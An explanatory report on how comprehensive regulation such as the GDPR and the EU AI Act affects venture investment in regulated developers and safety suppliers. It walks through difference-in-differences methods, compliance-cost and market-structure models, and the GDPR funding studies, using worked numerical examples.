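# Does comprehensive technology regulation raise or depress investment in safety-relevant firms?

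## Which firms are at issue, and how is a law's effect on investment measured?

Comprehensive regulation is a single law that sets duties for a whole technology or activity across many industries. The example economists have studied most closely is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It governs nearly every organisation that handles information about people. The EU's more recent AI Act sets duties for artificial-intelligence systems across many sectors. People have long argued about whether such laws attract investors to firms that deal with a risky technology or drive them away.

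The same law can raise investment in some firms and depress it in others. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, a European start-up that made its money from its app users' data needed a lawful basis for collecting those data and had to delete them when a user asked. It also risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever was higher, and investors would take these burdens into account. But the law also created customers for start-ups selling software that keeps records of users' consent. Liad Wagman, an economist who has studied the GDPR's effect on start-ups, discussed the results in an interview for AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*. He said that deals for European start-ups fell by about a third overall, while privacy and security start-ups received about 50% more investments a month, too few to make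 up the loss.

### Regulated developers and safety suppliers

A safety-relevant firm here means any firm whose conduct or products bear on a technology's risks. The app company is a regulated developer, meaning a firm that makes or runs the risky technology and must obey the rules. The consent-software company is a safety supplier, meaning a firm that sells testing, monitoring, security, audit or compliance tools to others. The categories overlap somewhat even in this example, because a company that stores consent records also handles personal data and so falls under the GDPR itself.

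A law is comprehensive if it applies broadly. In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of GDPR studies, Johnson (2023) describes the GDPR as a "law of the whole economy" that binds governments and charities as well as companies. The United States has no federal equivalent. Its federal privacy law covers only selected age groups and sectors, such as children, health care and finance (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*). A researcher studying a law on hospitals can compare them with other businesses in the same country, but a law that covers the whole economy leaves few unregulated businesses there to compare.

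The two groups are hard to separate in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are regulated developers under any AI safety law. Several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also employ teams to find and reduce the dangers of those models. Suppose investors put $20 billion into one such company, which spends 5% of it on safety work, and $0.5 billion into firms that sell testing tools. Investment in safety is then $0.5 billion if only suppliers count, $1.5 billion if the safety team also counts, and $20.5 billion if the whole developer counts as a safety company. These figures are invented, but anyone estimating real AI safety funding has to make the same choice. A law could also lead developers to hire their own testers instead of buying tests, so that safety spending rises while investment in suppliers stays flat.

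### How researchers count venture funding

Most of the evidence concerns venture funding, the money that investors put into young private firms in return for shares. A firm usually raises it in rounds, starting with small "angel" or "seed" investments and moving on to larger rounds labeled Series A, B, C and so on. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) treat each round as one deal. They group angel and seed rounds as early, Series A to C as main, and Series D and beyond, together with private equity and debt, as late.

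Researchers can then count deals or add up dollars, and the two measures may give different results. If nine deals are worth $2 million each and one is worth $180 million, the mean is $19.8 million and the median is $2 million. Losing the largest deal would reduce the number of deals by 10% and the total by 91%. Real data are similarly skewed. In the 2018 sample, the average deal was about $22 million in both Europe and the United States, but the median was $1.42 million in Europe and $3 million in the United States. When Jia and colleagues capped the largest weekly totals at $175 million, one estimate of the weekly loss for each European country and industry group fell from $13.90 million to $3.38 million. Counts are steadier. They are also more complete, because about a fifth of the deals in that sample lacked a dollar amount or a funding type.

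The choice of database also affects measured investment, especially for the youngest firms. In the 2025 study, early-stage deals made up 43% of the records in Crunchbase, which tracks technology start-ups and their angel investors, and 32% of those in VentureXpert, which leans towards venture capital funds. Neither database would record what a large company spends out of its own profits. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet and raises no venture rounds, so its safety work does not appear in these figures.

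### Market concentration

A law may also change who holds the market. Market concentration is how far a few firms hold most of it, and the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Suppose five firms have shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5. Then

$$40^2 + 30^2 + 15^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 = 1600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2850.$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. U.S. authorities screen mergers using the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, under which a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated and a merger that raises such a market's score by more than 100 points is presumed illegal.

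If the smallest firm closes because it cannot afford to comply and all its customers go to the leader, the index rises by 400 points, to 3,250. If they go to the firm with a 10% share instead, it rises by only 100. The same closure can therefore strengthen an incumbent (a large firm already established in the market) a lot or hardly at all, and a fall in venture deals is not enough to tell which has happened.

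### Difference-in-differences

The standard way to measure a law's effect on investment is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Counting deals before and after the law is not enough, because funding rises and falls for many other reasons. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (*Difference-in-Differences Designs*, 2026) call the method arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one in which the researcher did not choose who received the treatment.

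| Deals | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| United States | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −25 |

The estimate is a relative fall of 25 deals, although Europe lost only 5. The other 20 are deals Europe would have gained without the law, assuming it would have grown as the United States did, from 100 to 120. The headlines "the law cost Europe 25 deals" and "European deals slipped by 5%" could both be based on this table.

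Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the reasoning formally. Write $Y_t(1)$ for the number of deals in period $t$ with the law and $Y_t(0)$ for the number without it. The quantity of interest is the average effect on the affected group after the law, $E[Y_2(1)-Y_2(0)\mid \text{Europe}]$. Nobody can observe $Y_2(0)$ for Europe. Researchers fill the gap with the assumption of parallel trends:

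$$E[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\mid \text{Europe}] = E[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\mid \text{US}].$$

Adding the American change in investment to Europe's starting level gives an estimate of what European investment would have been without the law. This estimate also assumes that the law had no effect before its start date and did not affect the comparison group.

### Would Europe have followed the American trend?

The parallel trends assumption allows Europe to start from a lower level, as long as the gap would have stayed constant without the law. Whether the gap is constant depends on the units. If Europe starts at 50 deals and the United States at 100, and both grow by 20% with no law, Europe gains 10 deals and the United States gains 20. A comparison of raw counts would then show a 10-deal shortfall in Europe. Studies of the GDPR therefore often use regressions that compare growth rates in deal counts. Measured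 this way, the table above shows a fall of about 21%, since 95 is 21% below 120.

Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the law. Jia and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, found no statistically significant gap between European and American trends before April 2016. Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often have low power, so they can easily miss a real divergence. No test on earlier years can rule out a later shock, either. The GDPR took effect across the whole EU on one day, so its effect is mixed with that of anything else that happened to Europe or the United States around May 2018. An American boom caused by something else, such as the corporate tax cut of January 2018, would appear in the estimate as harm from the GDPR.

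The 2025 study's margins of error are probably too narrow. It computes them as though 24 European countries and 51 American jurisdictions were independent cases, on the ground that each country enforces the GDPR itself. Roth and colleagues recommend grouping the data at the level at which the treatment was independently assigned. The EU adopted the GDPR once for all its members, which looks much more like one case than 24, though differences in national enforcement partly justify treating the countries separately.

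### When did the law begin?

The GDPR has two plausible start dates, more than two years apart. Suppose investors had already grown wary by the time of the "before" count, and Europe would otherwise have had 108 deals instead of 100. Without the law it would then have reached 128, so the true effect is a fall of 33, but the table still shows a fall of 25. Anticipation can also make the estimated fall too large. If investors hurried 8 deals through ahead of the deadline, the true baseline was 92 and the true effect is a fall of 17. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) generalizes this by separating the decision to adopt a policy from its start. If trends would have been parallel without the decision, the usual formula yields the effect of the policy minus the effect of anticipating it.

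The 2018 study is vulnerable to this problem because its data run from July 2017 to September 2018, so its whole "before" period falls after the GDPR's adoption. The later studies use earlier data and estimate the effects at the two dates separately. The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports considerably smaller effects after the 2016 adoption than after the 2018 start, which suggests that the distortion was modest. Even May 2018 is an imprecise start date, because the large platforms on which start-ups depend announced new rules some weeks earlier, and Johnson notes that regulators did not fine websites and their advertising suppliers until the end of 2020. A divergence before the official start is hard to interpret because it may reflect anticipation, trends that were never parallel, or both, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation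 and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains. The AI Act's duties begin in stages, so studies of it could use any of several start dates.

### Was the comparison group unaffected?

This is the hardest condition to meet when a law has worldwide reach. Suppose investors would have made 10 of the 120 American deals in the table in Europe if the law had not existed. Without that relocation, Europe would have 105 deals and the United States 110, and the estimate would fall from 25 to 5. The 10 relocated deals widen the measured gap by 20 because each lowers the European count by one and raises the American count by one, while the worldwide total stays the same.

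Jia and colleagues warned that their 2018 results overestimated the effect if money moved to American ventures. Johnson's review gives the opposite direction for this bias, which the arithmetic does not support. Jia and colleagues' 2025 paper strengthens the concern, since it finds that American investors pulled back from European ventures much more sharply than European investors did.

The comparison can also understate the European loss, because the GDPR binds foreign firms that target people in the EU, such as Johnson's example of a Canadian online shop that ships there. Some international firms also apply its rules to all their customers because one system is cheaper to run than two. Suppose the GDPR prevented 10 deals in the United States, and Europe and the United States would each have reached 130 without it. The true European loss is 35, but the table still shows a loss of 25. *Difference-in-Differences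 with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) proves that a spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the opposite direction to the spillover.

Butts's remedy is to treat units close to the affected area separately and compare the affected units with those further away. This works when spillovers fade with distance, as they do around a new hospital, but Butts says it fails for large shocks that travel through the whole economy. Venture capital moves easily between continents, so there may be no units far enough away to be unaffected. Researchers have tried other comparisons, including countries outside both the EU and the United States, and European firms that depend heavily on data against those that depend on it less. The comparison within Europe avoids comparing across the Atlantic, but it can still count the same money twice, because an investor can move it from a data company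 to a biscuit company in the same city.

Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, find that when affected and unaffected firms compete in one market, the measured gap between them reflects how readily buyers switch from one to the other. In their basic model, the gap gives no information about what would happen if the policy covered every firm. Similarly, a large gap in investment between Europe and the United States may mainly reflect how easily investors can move money between the two. If every major jurisdiction adopted the same AI safety rules, investors would have far fewer places to move it, and total funding could fall by much less than the gap implies, or by more.

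## Why might a law cut investment in some firms and raise it in others?

Investors back a firm when they expect its profits to repay them. A law can change how much profit they expect and how sure they can be of it. The same legal duty may eliminate one firm's profit while bringing another its first customers.

### Fixed compliance costs

A fixed compliance cost is the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with the size of the firm. An assessment of an AI hiring tool, for example, may cost about the same whether ten employers use the tool or ten thousand do. A firm is worth starting, or keeping open, only if

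$$m \times S > F,$$

where $S$ is its expected yearly sales, $m$ is its margin (the profit left from each euro of sales after all other costs) and $F$ is the yearly fixed cost of complying.

Suppose $F$ is €400,000, the highest estimate that *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites for some types of AI system under the EU AI Act. The effects on two firms that pay $F$ every year and have a margin of 15% are as follows.

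| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €2 million | €2 billion |
| Profit before the duty | €300,000 | €300 million |
| Compliance cost | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Profit after the duty | −€100,000 | €299.6 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |

The small firm closes or never opens. At this margin, a firm needs about €2.7 million in sales to break even. A small firm with a 25% margin would survive, but its profit would fall from €500,000 to €100,000. An investor who values firms at ten times profit would then value it at €1 million instead of €5 million. Funding can therefore fall sharply even if no firm closes.

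Lawmakers can spare small firms by reserving the heaviest duties for large ones, as India's data protection law does for the largest data processors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this design. But it gives firms near the threshold a reason to stay small. French labour rules become much heavier at 50 employees, and *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that just below that size, the share of innovating firms fell sharply and firms responded less to new demand. According to an MIT Sloan summary, the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profit and reduced total innovation by around 5.4%.

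### Customers for safety suppliers

Some of what regulated firms spend on compliance becomes income for safety suppliers. Suppose the €400,000 duty covers 500 firms with €2 million in revenue and ten with €2 billion. If they all stayed in business, they would spend €204 million a year on compliance. But a small firm needs a margin of at least 20% to stay in business, and perhaps only 300 have one. Those 300 and the ten large firms would spend €124 million. If they bought half of that work from suppliers, the suppliers would earn €62 million a year.

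Only €4 million of the €124 million comes from the ten large firms, so exempting the small firms would protect them but remove nearly all of the suppliers' customers. This depends on every firm facing the same cost. If the large firms instead had to spend 0.5% of their revenue, or €10 million each, they alone would spend €100 million.

Suppliers can also lower the fixed cost. *Regulatory Democratization* (Oranburg, 2019) describes start-ups that help other entrepreneurs solve compliance problems. If one of these start-ups sold the whole assessment as software for €150,000, a small firm with a 15% margin would keep half its profit and stay open. All 510 firms could then afford it, and if all of them bought it, suppliers would earn €76.5 million, more than they earned from the expensive version.

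### Privacy rules and small firms

A rule can favour large firms even if complying costs firms nothing. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) models a law that makes firms ask each consumer for consent before using their data. In the paper's 2011 draft, a generalist website, such as a news aggregator, covers everything a consumer wants to read, while a specialist, such as a celebrity gossip site, is deciding whether to enter with better coverage of one niche. Each consent request takes a fixed amount of the consumer's time and effort, $d$, however much they then use the site.

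Suppose the niche makes up a share $s$ of the consumer's interests, the specialist's quality is $q_H$, and the other site's is $q_L$. Adding the specialist is then worth $s(q_H - q_L)$ to the consumer, who will consent only if this exceeds $d$. A specialist that cannot get consent has to sell untargeted advertising, which pays less.

Suppose a niche makes up 20% of a consumer's interests, and a specialist would serve it with quality 12 while a generalist offers quality 10. Covering all of the consumer's interests would bring in 10 from targeted advertising or 4 from untargeted advertising, and entry costs 1.5. Without the law, the specialist enters and earns 20% of 10, which is 2, and the generalist earns the other 8. Now suppose the law requires consent for targeted advertising, and consenting to each firm lowers the consumer's satisfaction by 1. The specialist adds only 0.4 to the consumer's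 satisfaction (20% of the quality difference of 2), so the consumer refuses. Untargeted advertising would bring the specialist 0.8, less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. The consumer still consents to the generalist, which offers far more, and the generalist's revenue rises from 8 to 10.

If the specialist charged a price, it could offer a discount to compensate users for the bother of giving consent. Campbell and colleagues find that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so the effect is strongest for free services funded by advertising. When firms in their model can invest in quality, the incumbent never invests more under the law than without it, and the entrant invests more only if its idea is good enough to overcome the burden of consent. The researchers suggest standard consent forms, which would lower $d$, or a single consent that covers all firms.

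The model assumes that consumers do not care how firms use their data, apart from the bother of consenting, so it leaves out the possibility that a law could win customers for a small site by making people trust it. It also covers only the sites, whereas *Digital Advertising and Market Structure* models the advertisers as well and tests its model on an Apple feature that limited the use of consumer data. American firms that advertised on Meta spent less on advertising once it became less effective.

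### Ideas that move into established firms

A law may also change where people develop their ideas. *The 80/20 rule* (Krasteva, Sharma and Wagman, 2015) models an employee who has an idea and can pursue it with their employer or in a start-up. The employer helps to explore the idea but takes some of the proceeds. The employee leaves for a start-up if the idea would do little to help or harm the employer's existing business, and stays if the effect would be strong. If the effect would be moderate, the employee explores the idea at work and then leaves to develop it.

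Jia and colleagues, one of whom helped develop this model, use it to argue that higher compliance costs for small firms move innovation into established ones. Suppose an employee has an idea worth €1 million. They would keep €500,000 if they developed it at their firm, or €800,000 at a start-up after €200,000 in set-up costs, so they would leave. If a law added €400,000 to the start-up's costs, they would keep only €400,000 by leaving, so they would stay. The invention would still happen, but it would no longer appear in the data as a venture deal.

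### Waiting for an unclear rule

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what a rule will require, when it will apply or how it will be enforced. It matters because investors usually cannot get their money back if a rule turns out badly, but they can often wait before investing. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that irreversible spending is especially sensitive to risk, so stable and credible policy is important for encouraging it.

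Suppose an investor can put €10 million into a start-up just before regulators decide how to apply a new law. A light version and a strict version are equally likely, and the stake will be worth €18 million under the light one and €4 million under the strict one. On average it will be worth €11 million, so investing now brings an expected gain of €1 million. If the investor waits a year, they can invest only if regulators choose the light version. That gives them a 50% chance of gaining €8 million, which is worth €3.6 million today at a 10% discount rate, or €2.6 million more than investing now. Another investor might take the deal in the meantime, but waiting is still better if the chance of the deal remaining available is above about 28%.

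Whether the investor waits depends on how far apart the two outcomes are. If the stake would be worth €12 million under the light version and €10 million under the strict one, the average is still €11 million, but waiting is worth only €0.9 million, so the investor goes ahead. An unclear law can therefore delay deals even if investors expect it to be no harsher on average than a clear one. According to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), the usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out the value of waiting, which can be large.

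In the first example, the investor returns if the light version of the rule is adopted and never invests if the strict one is, so only some of the missing deals eventually happen. Investors in start-ups can also put in a little now and more later, which would reduce the amount raised more than the number of deals. Clear guidance should bring deals forward without weakening the rule, and researchers can look for this effect in medical-device approvals.

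### A rule that vouches for quality

A law can raise investment in the regulated firms themselves if buyers cannot judge their products. Suppose half the AI legal assistants on sale are reliable and worth €100 a month to a law firm, and the rest are worth €20. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most €60. If a reliable assistant costs €70 a month to provide, its makers will leave the market and only the unreliable assistants will remain. Economists call this the lemons problem. If a law keeps unreliable assistants off the market, buyers will pay up to €100, and makers of reliable ones can earn up to €30 a month from each customer.

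DoNotPay is a real example of the problem. The company advertised the "world's first robot lawyer" and faced a US Federal Trade Commission complaint over deceptive claims (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*).

The rule helps reliable makers only if buyers can trust the test. If half of the unreliable assistants pass, buyers will pay only about €73 for an approved one, and reliable makers' margin shrinks to €3 before the cost of the test. Newcomers probably gain most from a trustworthy test, since buyers already know the established firms.

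### Redirected invention

Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, argued in 1991 that strict but well-designed rules push firms to invent things that repay some or all of the cost of complying. This is known as the Porter hypothesis. A related theory, directed technical change, holds that research goes where firms expect the most profit, so a rule that makes dirty or dangerous products less profitable should move research towards cleaner or safer ones. Neither theory requires total invention to rise.

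Jia and colleagues contrast Porter's argument with a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer, which found little evidence that an industry's compliance costs were related to its number of patent applications. That finding is evidence against a large overall gain or loss in innovation. It is much weaker evidence about which kinds of inventions firms pursue, because the total number of patents stays the same if engineers drop ten inventions of one kind and make ten of another.

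The scope of a rule also affects what firms invent. According to ITIF's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (2011), narrow rules are likely to lead to more inventions that take a product outside the rule, as opposed to inventions that help it comply. For example, a law covering only AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation would encourage developers to get the same performance with just under that amount. Their investors would be paying for research that the law prompted but that did nothing for safety.

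### Minimum safety standards in AI markets

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how a minimum safety standard affects a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, for example travel agencies with booking chatbots. The model lowers the firms' costs but causes accidents, such as wrong legal advice about a cancellation, and the firms pay for these. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm, and then bargains with each firm over fees. Each firm adds its own safety training, and the firms compete for customers.

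Without regulation, a firm tops up the provider's training until another unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents. This happens at a total of

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the cost of a unit of training, $b$ is the cost of accidents when there is almost no training, $\beta$ is how quickly training reduces them, and $A$ is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs.

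To see what a standard does, suppose ten firms each gain €300 million from using the model, before safety costs. Accidents cost each firm €10 billion divided by its units of training, each unit costs the firm €1 million, and $\beta$ is 1. The formula gives $k_m = \sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The provider spends €50 million on training worth 20 units to every firm, and each firm adds the other 80. After €80 million for its own training and €100 million for accidents, each firm has a net gain of €120 million. If the provider charges each firm half of that gain, it makes €550 million after paying for its own training.

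| Minimum standard for each product | Units each firm adds | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | €550 million |
| 60 | 80 | €550 million |
| 150 | 130 | €467 million |
| 250 | 230 | €100 million |
| 280 | 260 | −€29 million |

A standard of 60 changes nothing because the firms already exceed it. A standard of 150 makes the ten firms spend another €500 million in total on safety training, some of which could go to suppliers. It also reduces the provider's profit, and probably what investors would pay for a share in the provider. The provider's profit reaches zero at a standard of about 273. If the standard is stricter than that, the provider leaves the market, and the suppliers lose these customers too.

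A standard for the provider's own training, by contrast, can move work from the firms to the provider without raising total safety. Suppose a regulator requires enough training to be worth 50 units to each firm. The provider's bill rises from €50 million to about €312 million, because each addition of general-purpose data helps less than the last. Each firm then cuts its own training from 80 units to 50, so total safety stays at 100. Safety rises only if the standard requires more than 100 units from the provider alone.

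*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak standard for the downstream firm alone can make the final product less safe than no standard, because the provider can cut its own safety work knowing that the firm must still meet the minimum. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and leave both better off. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using simpler cost functions and not directly modelling competition between downstream firms. Which model is more realistic depends largely on whether customers and competitors already push firms beyond a weak standard. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce the standard perfectly.

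Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether a standard keeps out new ones. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses that question and finds that safety demands can help newcomers. It assumes that the public and regulators watch an incumbent more closely, so the incumbent must give up more performance for safety. A newcomer can then match it with much less data. In settings based on language models, a 16-fold increase in the incumbent's data may raise the amount the newcomer needs only eightfold, and eventually that amount stops growing. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the two companies' safety requirements converge, so a law that held both to the same standard would eliminate it.

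Qian and colleagues consider rules that affect competition, such as a ban on misleading claims about AI products, and do not include a minimum safety standard. In their model, a provider charges two downstream firms for adapting its model with their data and for running it. Demand for firm $i$'s product is

$$d_i = 1 + (q_i - p_i) + \theta_q(q_i - q_j) + \theta_p(p_j - p_i),$$

with $p$ for price, $q$ for quality and two $\theta$ terms that measure how readily customers switch between the firms. If $\theta_q$ is 2, a firm that improves its quality by one unit while its rival stands still gains three units of demand. If both improve by one unit, each gains only one. Rules that help customers compare quality raise $\theta_q$, so both firms buy more of the provider's services to avoid falling behind. Qian and colleagues find that this always raises the provider's profit, always lowers the downstream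 firms' profits and always benefits consumers. Rules that sharpen price competition can have the opposite effect on profits. They reduce the provider's profit if competition over quality is already strong, and sometimes raise the downstream firms' profits because the provider cuts its fees.

Both models cover markets in which a large provider sells to smaller firms. In Tsoy's model a minimum standard lowers the provider's profit, while in Qian and colleagues' model better information about quality raises it. An AI law could both set a minimum standard and improve information about quality, so a provider's share price or funding after the law passed would reflect the combined effect.

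### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | What should happen if it is important |
|---|---|
| Fixed compliance costs | Funding falls most for the smallest regulated firms and stays low. Large firms gain market share. Firms gather just below any size threshold. |
| Ideas moving into established firms | Start-up deals fall while large firms' research spending rises. |
| Waiting | Funding falls while the rules are unclear, then partly recovers once they settle, even if the law is no weaker. |
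| Customers for suppliers | Funding for suppliers rises, especially if the law covers many firms and regulators enforce it. |
| Vouching for quality | Sales and funding rise for regulated firms that comply, especially little-known ones. |
| Redirected invention | Total funding or patenting changes little, but its mix changes. |

Several of these predictions look alike in the first year. Fixed costs and waiting would both reduce early deals, and researchers cannot separate the two effects in a study that ends a few months after a law takes effect. They need to know whether deals recover after regulators have issued guidance and decided their first cases. Data on start-ups alone also cannot show whether a lost deal meant a lost invention, because a large company may have pursued the same idea.

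## Did Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, reduce venture funding?

The GDPR probably reduced venture funding for at least the first year, largely because American investors became more cautious about European start-ups. The size of the effect is less certain than the commonly quoted figure of 26% suggests, and nobody has shown whether it lasted.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR covers almost any handling of information about identifiable people. A firm needs a legal basis for each use, such as the person's consent, and it must state its purpose in advance and collect no more than that purpose requires. People can see, correct and delete their data, and the firm normally has a month to respond. Firms must also keep the data secure, assess the risks of dangerous uses, report breaches and document their compliance, and some must appoint a data protection officer. Martin and von Grafenstein,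 in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the evidence, note that few of these rules were new, because the EU had adopted a data protection directive in 1995. The fines, of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, were far larger than before. The law also sets out principles and leaves each firm to work out how they apply to its product, so an investor in 2018 could not be sure which products complied.

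### The first estimate

Jia and colleagues (2018) used 21,726 funding rounds that Crunchbase recorded between July 2017 and September 2018. They counted the rounds each week in 24 EU countries, the 50 American states and Washington, D.C., and adjusted for unemployment, prices, interest rates and GDP. After the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Europe had 17.6% fewer weekly deals than the American trend implied, and the researchers reported that the average deal raised 39.6% less.

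The reported 39.6% fall in deal size is too high. The regression used the logarithm of deal size and gave a coefficient of −0.396, which corresponds to a fall of $1 - e^{-0.396}$, or about 33%. The researchers made this conversion for the number of deals, where a coefficient of −0.194 became 17.6%, but not for deal size.

The estimate for the number of deals also depends on the method. Leaving out May 2018, when the large platforms were already changing their rules, raises it to 22.8%. A simpler regression gives 9.1%, which is only weakly significant.

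Only about four months of these data come after the law took effect, and they are mostly summer months. If European investors slow down more in August than American ones, holidays explain some of the measured fall. The researchers also compiled the dataset on 1 October 2018, the day after the period ended. Crunchbase may not record a small deal until months later, so if it records European deals more slowly than American ones, the data for the last few weeks would undercount European deals more than American ones.

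The paper's estimate of lost jobs, 3,604 to 29,819 at start-ups up to three years old, is even rougher. Crunchbase gives staff numbers only in bands, such as 1 to 10, so the money raised per employee could be anywhere from $123,000 to $1.02 million a year. The calculation assumes that jobs disappear in proportion to funding, and it leaves out any jobs the law created, such as those for privacy officers.

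### Five years of data

The version published in *Marketing Science* covers January 2014 to April 2019 and adds deals from VentureXpert. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports 26.1% fewer monthly deals in Europe relative to the United States. The longer period includes several summers, so the holidays are unlikely to explain the result. The gap is similar when Europe is compared with the rest of the world, so an American boom alone cannot account for it. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) lists the main countries in that comparison group as Australia, Canada, China, Israel, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

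Young firms lost more deals than average, as one would expect if fixed compliance costs mattered. Deals fell by 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and by 34% at the early stage. The 2018 paper found a fall of 19.0% for ventures up to three years old and no significant change for those between three and nine, but a fall of 29.5% for those over nine. Fixed costs can hardly explain the larger fall among the oldest firms. Wagman also told AdExchanger that some of the biggest drops came from mature start-ups looking for large late rounds.

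Ventures that depended heavily on data had about 31% fewer deals, relative to both the United States and the rest of the world. The average fall for all ventures was 26.1%, so the others must have lost deals too. If the two groups were equally large, the less data-dependent ventures lost about 21%, and the extra loss from depending on data was about 12%. The GDPR could still have caused the fall common to both groups, because nearly every firm holds data about customers or staff, but so could something else that was happening in Europe. The 2018 paper's results raise the same doubt, because deals in health care and finance fell about as much as deals in other technology, even though American start-ups in those two sectors already faced strict privacy laws.

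The timing of the declines is better evidence that the law reduced funding. Deals for ventures that sell to consumers fell after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, while deals for ventures that sell to businesses fell only once enforcement began. There is no obvious reason a general European slump would affect them in that order. First funding rounds fell by 22.7% for consumer ventures and 12.4% for business ventures.

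### American investors

If uncertainty about the GDPR put investors off, the effect should be strongest for those who know European regulators least. In *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2019) tested this by grouping investors by their distance from the venture. In a 2021 summary, they estimated that, relative to American ventures, European ventures had 22.2% fewer deals with investors from outside the EU, 15.8% fewer with investors from other EU countries and 12.1% fewer with investors from their own country. Investors who had led a European venture's earlier round, and so already knew the company, were also 31.7% less likely to lead its next one.

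The June 2025 version compared American with European investors. Jia and colleagues found that after May 2018, American investors led 20.6% fewer deals in the EU and invested 13.2% less money. European investors led 13.0% fewer deals and invested 4.5% less, but neither fall was statistically significant. European investors may still have pulled back, because a 13% fall is large and the data were too noisy to distinguish it from zero. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the research organisation that issued the paper, puts the loss of American money at about $1.6 billion a year.

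Some American investors stayed but took a smaller role, joining rounds led by European investors, which gave them a partner who understood the local regulator. Jia and colleagues report that the probability of a deal with both American and European investors rose by about 37%, while according to the NBER summary the share rose by 37 percentage points. From a starting share of 10%, the first would raise it to 13.7% and the second to 47%, so the summary is probably mistaken.

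The current version of Jia and colleagues' study uses a different design and lists Yongjang Kyle Seo as an author in place of Jia. Its main result is a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds that include American investors but no European ones, in European industries highly exposed to data rules.

The 19.2% covers only rounds without European investors, so it measures something different from the earlier 20.6%. Suppose an American fund would have backed a start-up alone but, because of the GDPR, brings in a Berlin fund as a partner. The round drops out of the count, yet the start-up still gets its money. The 2025 version found this kind of shift, so some of the 19.2% may reflect a change of partners. The researchers now put more weight on who evaluates and leads European deals. That could matter a good deal to a start-up that wants American contacts, but it is a narrower claim than saying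 Europe lost a fifth of its American funding.

### How the triple difference works

An ordinary difference-in-differences compares Europe with the United States before and after the law. A triple difference also compares industries the law affects heavily with industries it affects lightly. The numbers below are invented.

| Deals | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, data-heavy industries | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
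| United States, data-heavy industries | 200 | 260 | 1.30 |
| Europe, other industries | 100 | 108 | 1.08 |
| United States, other industries | 200 | 240 | 1.20 |

In data-heavy industries, Europe did 0.90/1.30 = 0.69 times as well as the United States, a relative fall of 31%. In other industries it did 1.08/1.20 = 0.90 times as well, a fall of 10%. The triple difference divides one ratio by the other:

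$$\frac{0.90/1.30}{1.08/1.20} \approx 0.77.$$

The estimated effect is a fall of 23%. The method removes the 10% fall in other industries, which serves as an estimate of whatever held back European start-ups in general. This is an improvement because a shock that hit every European industry equally is no longer attributed to the GDPR.

The method assumes that without the law, the gap between Europe and the United States would have changed by the same proportion in data-heavy industries as in others. An American boom in data-heavy industries alone would break this assumption, and AI is the obvious candidate. Martin and von Grafenstein report that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated. They use this to criticize a different study, which attributed Europe's slower growth in cloud computing to the GDPR, but it applies here too. According to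 PPC Land's *How Europe's Privacy Gamble Is Costing Billions in Lost Tech Investment*, the 2025 version counted ventures with AI among their keywords as data-related. If the current version also includes AI in the exposed industries, the American AI boom could explain some of the 19.2%. The data end in 2019, however, so they can include only part of that boom.

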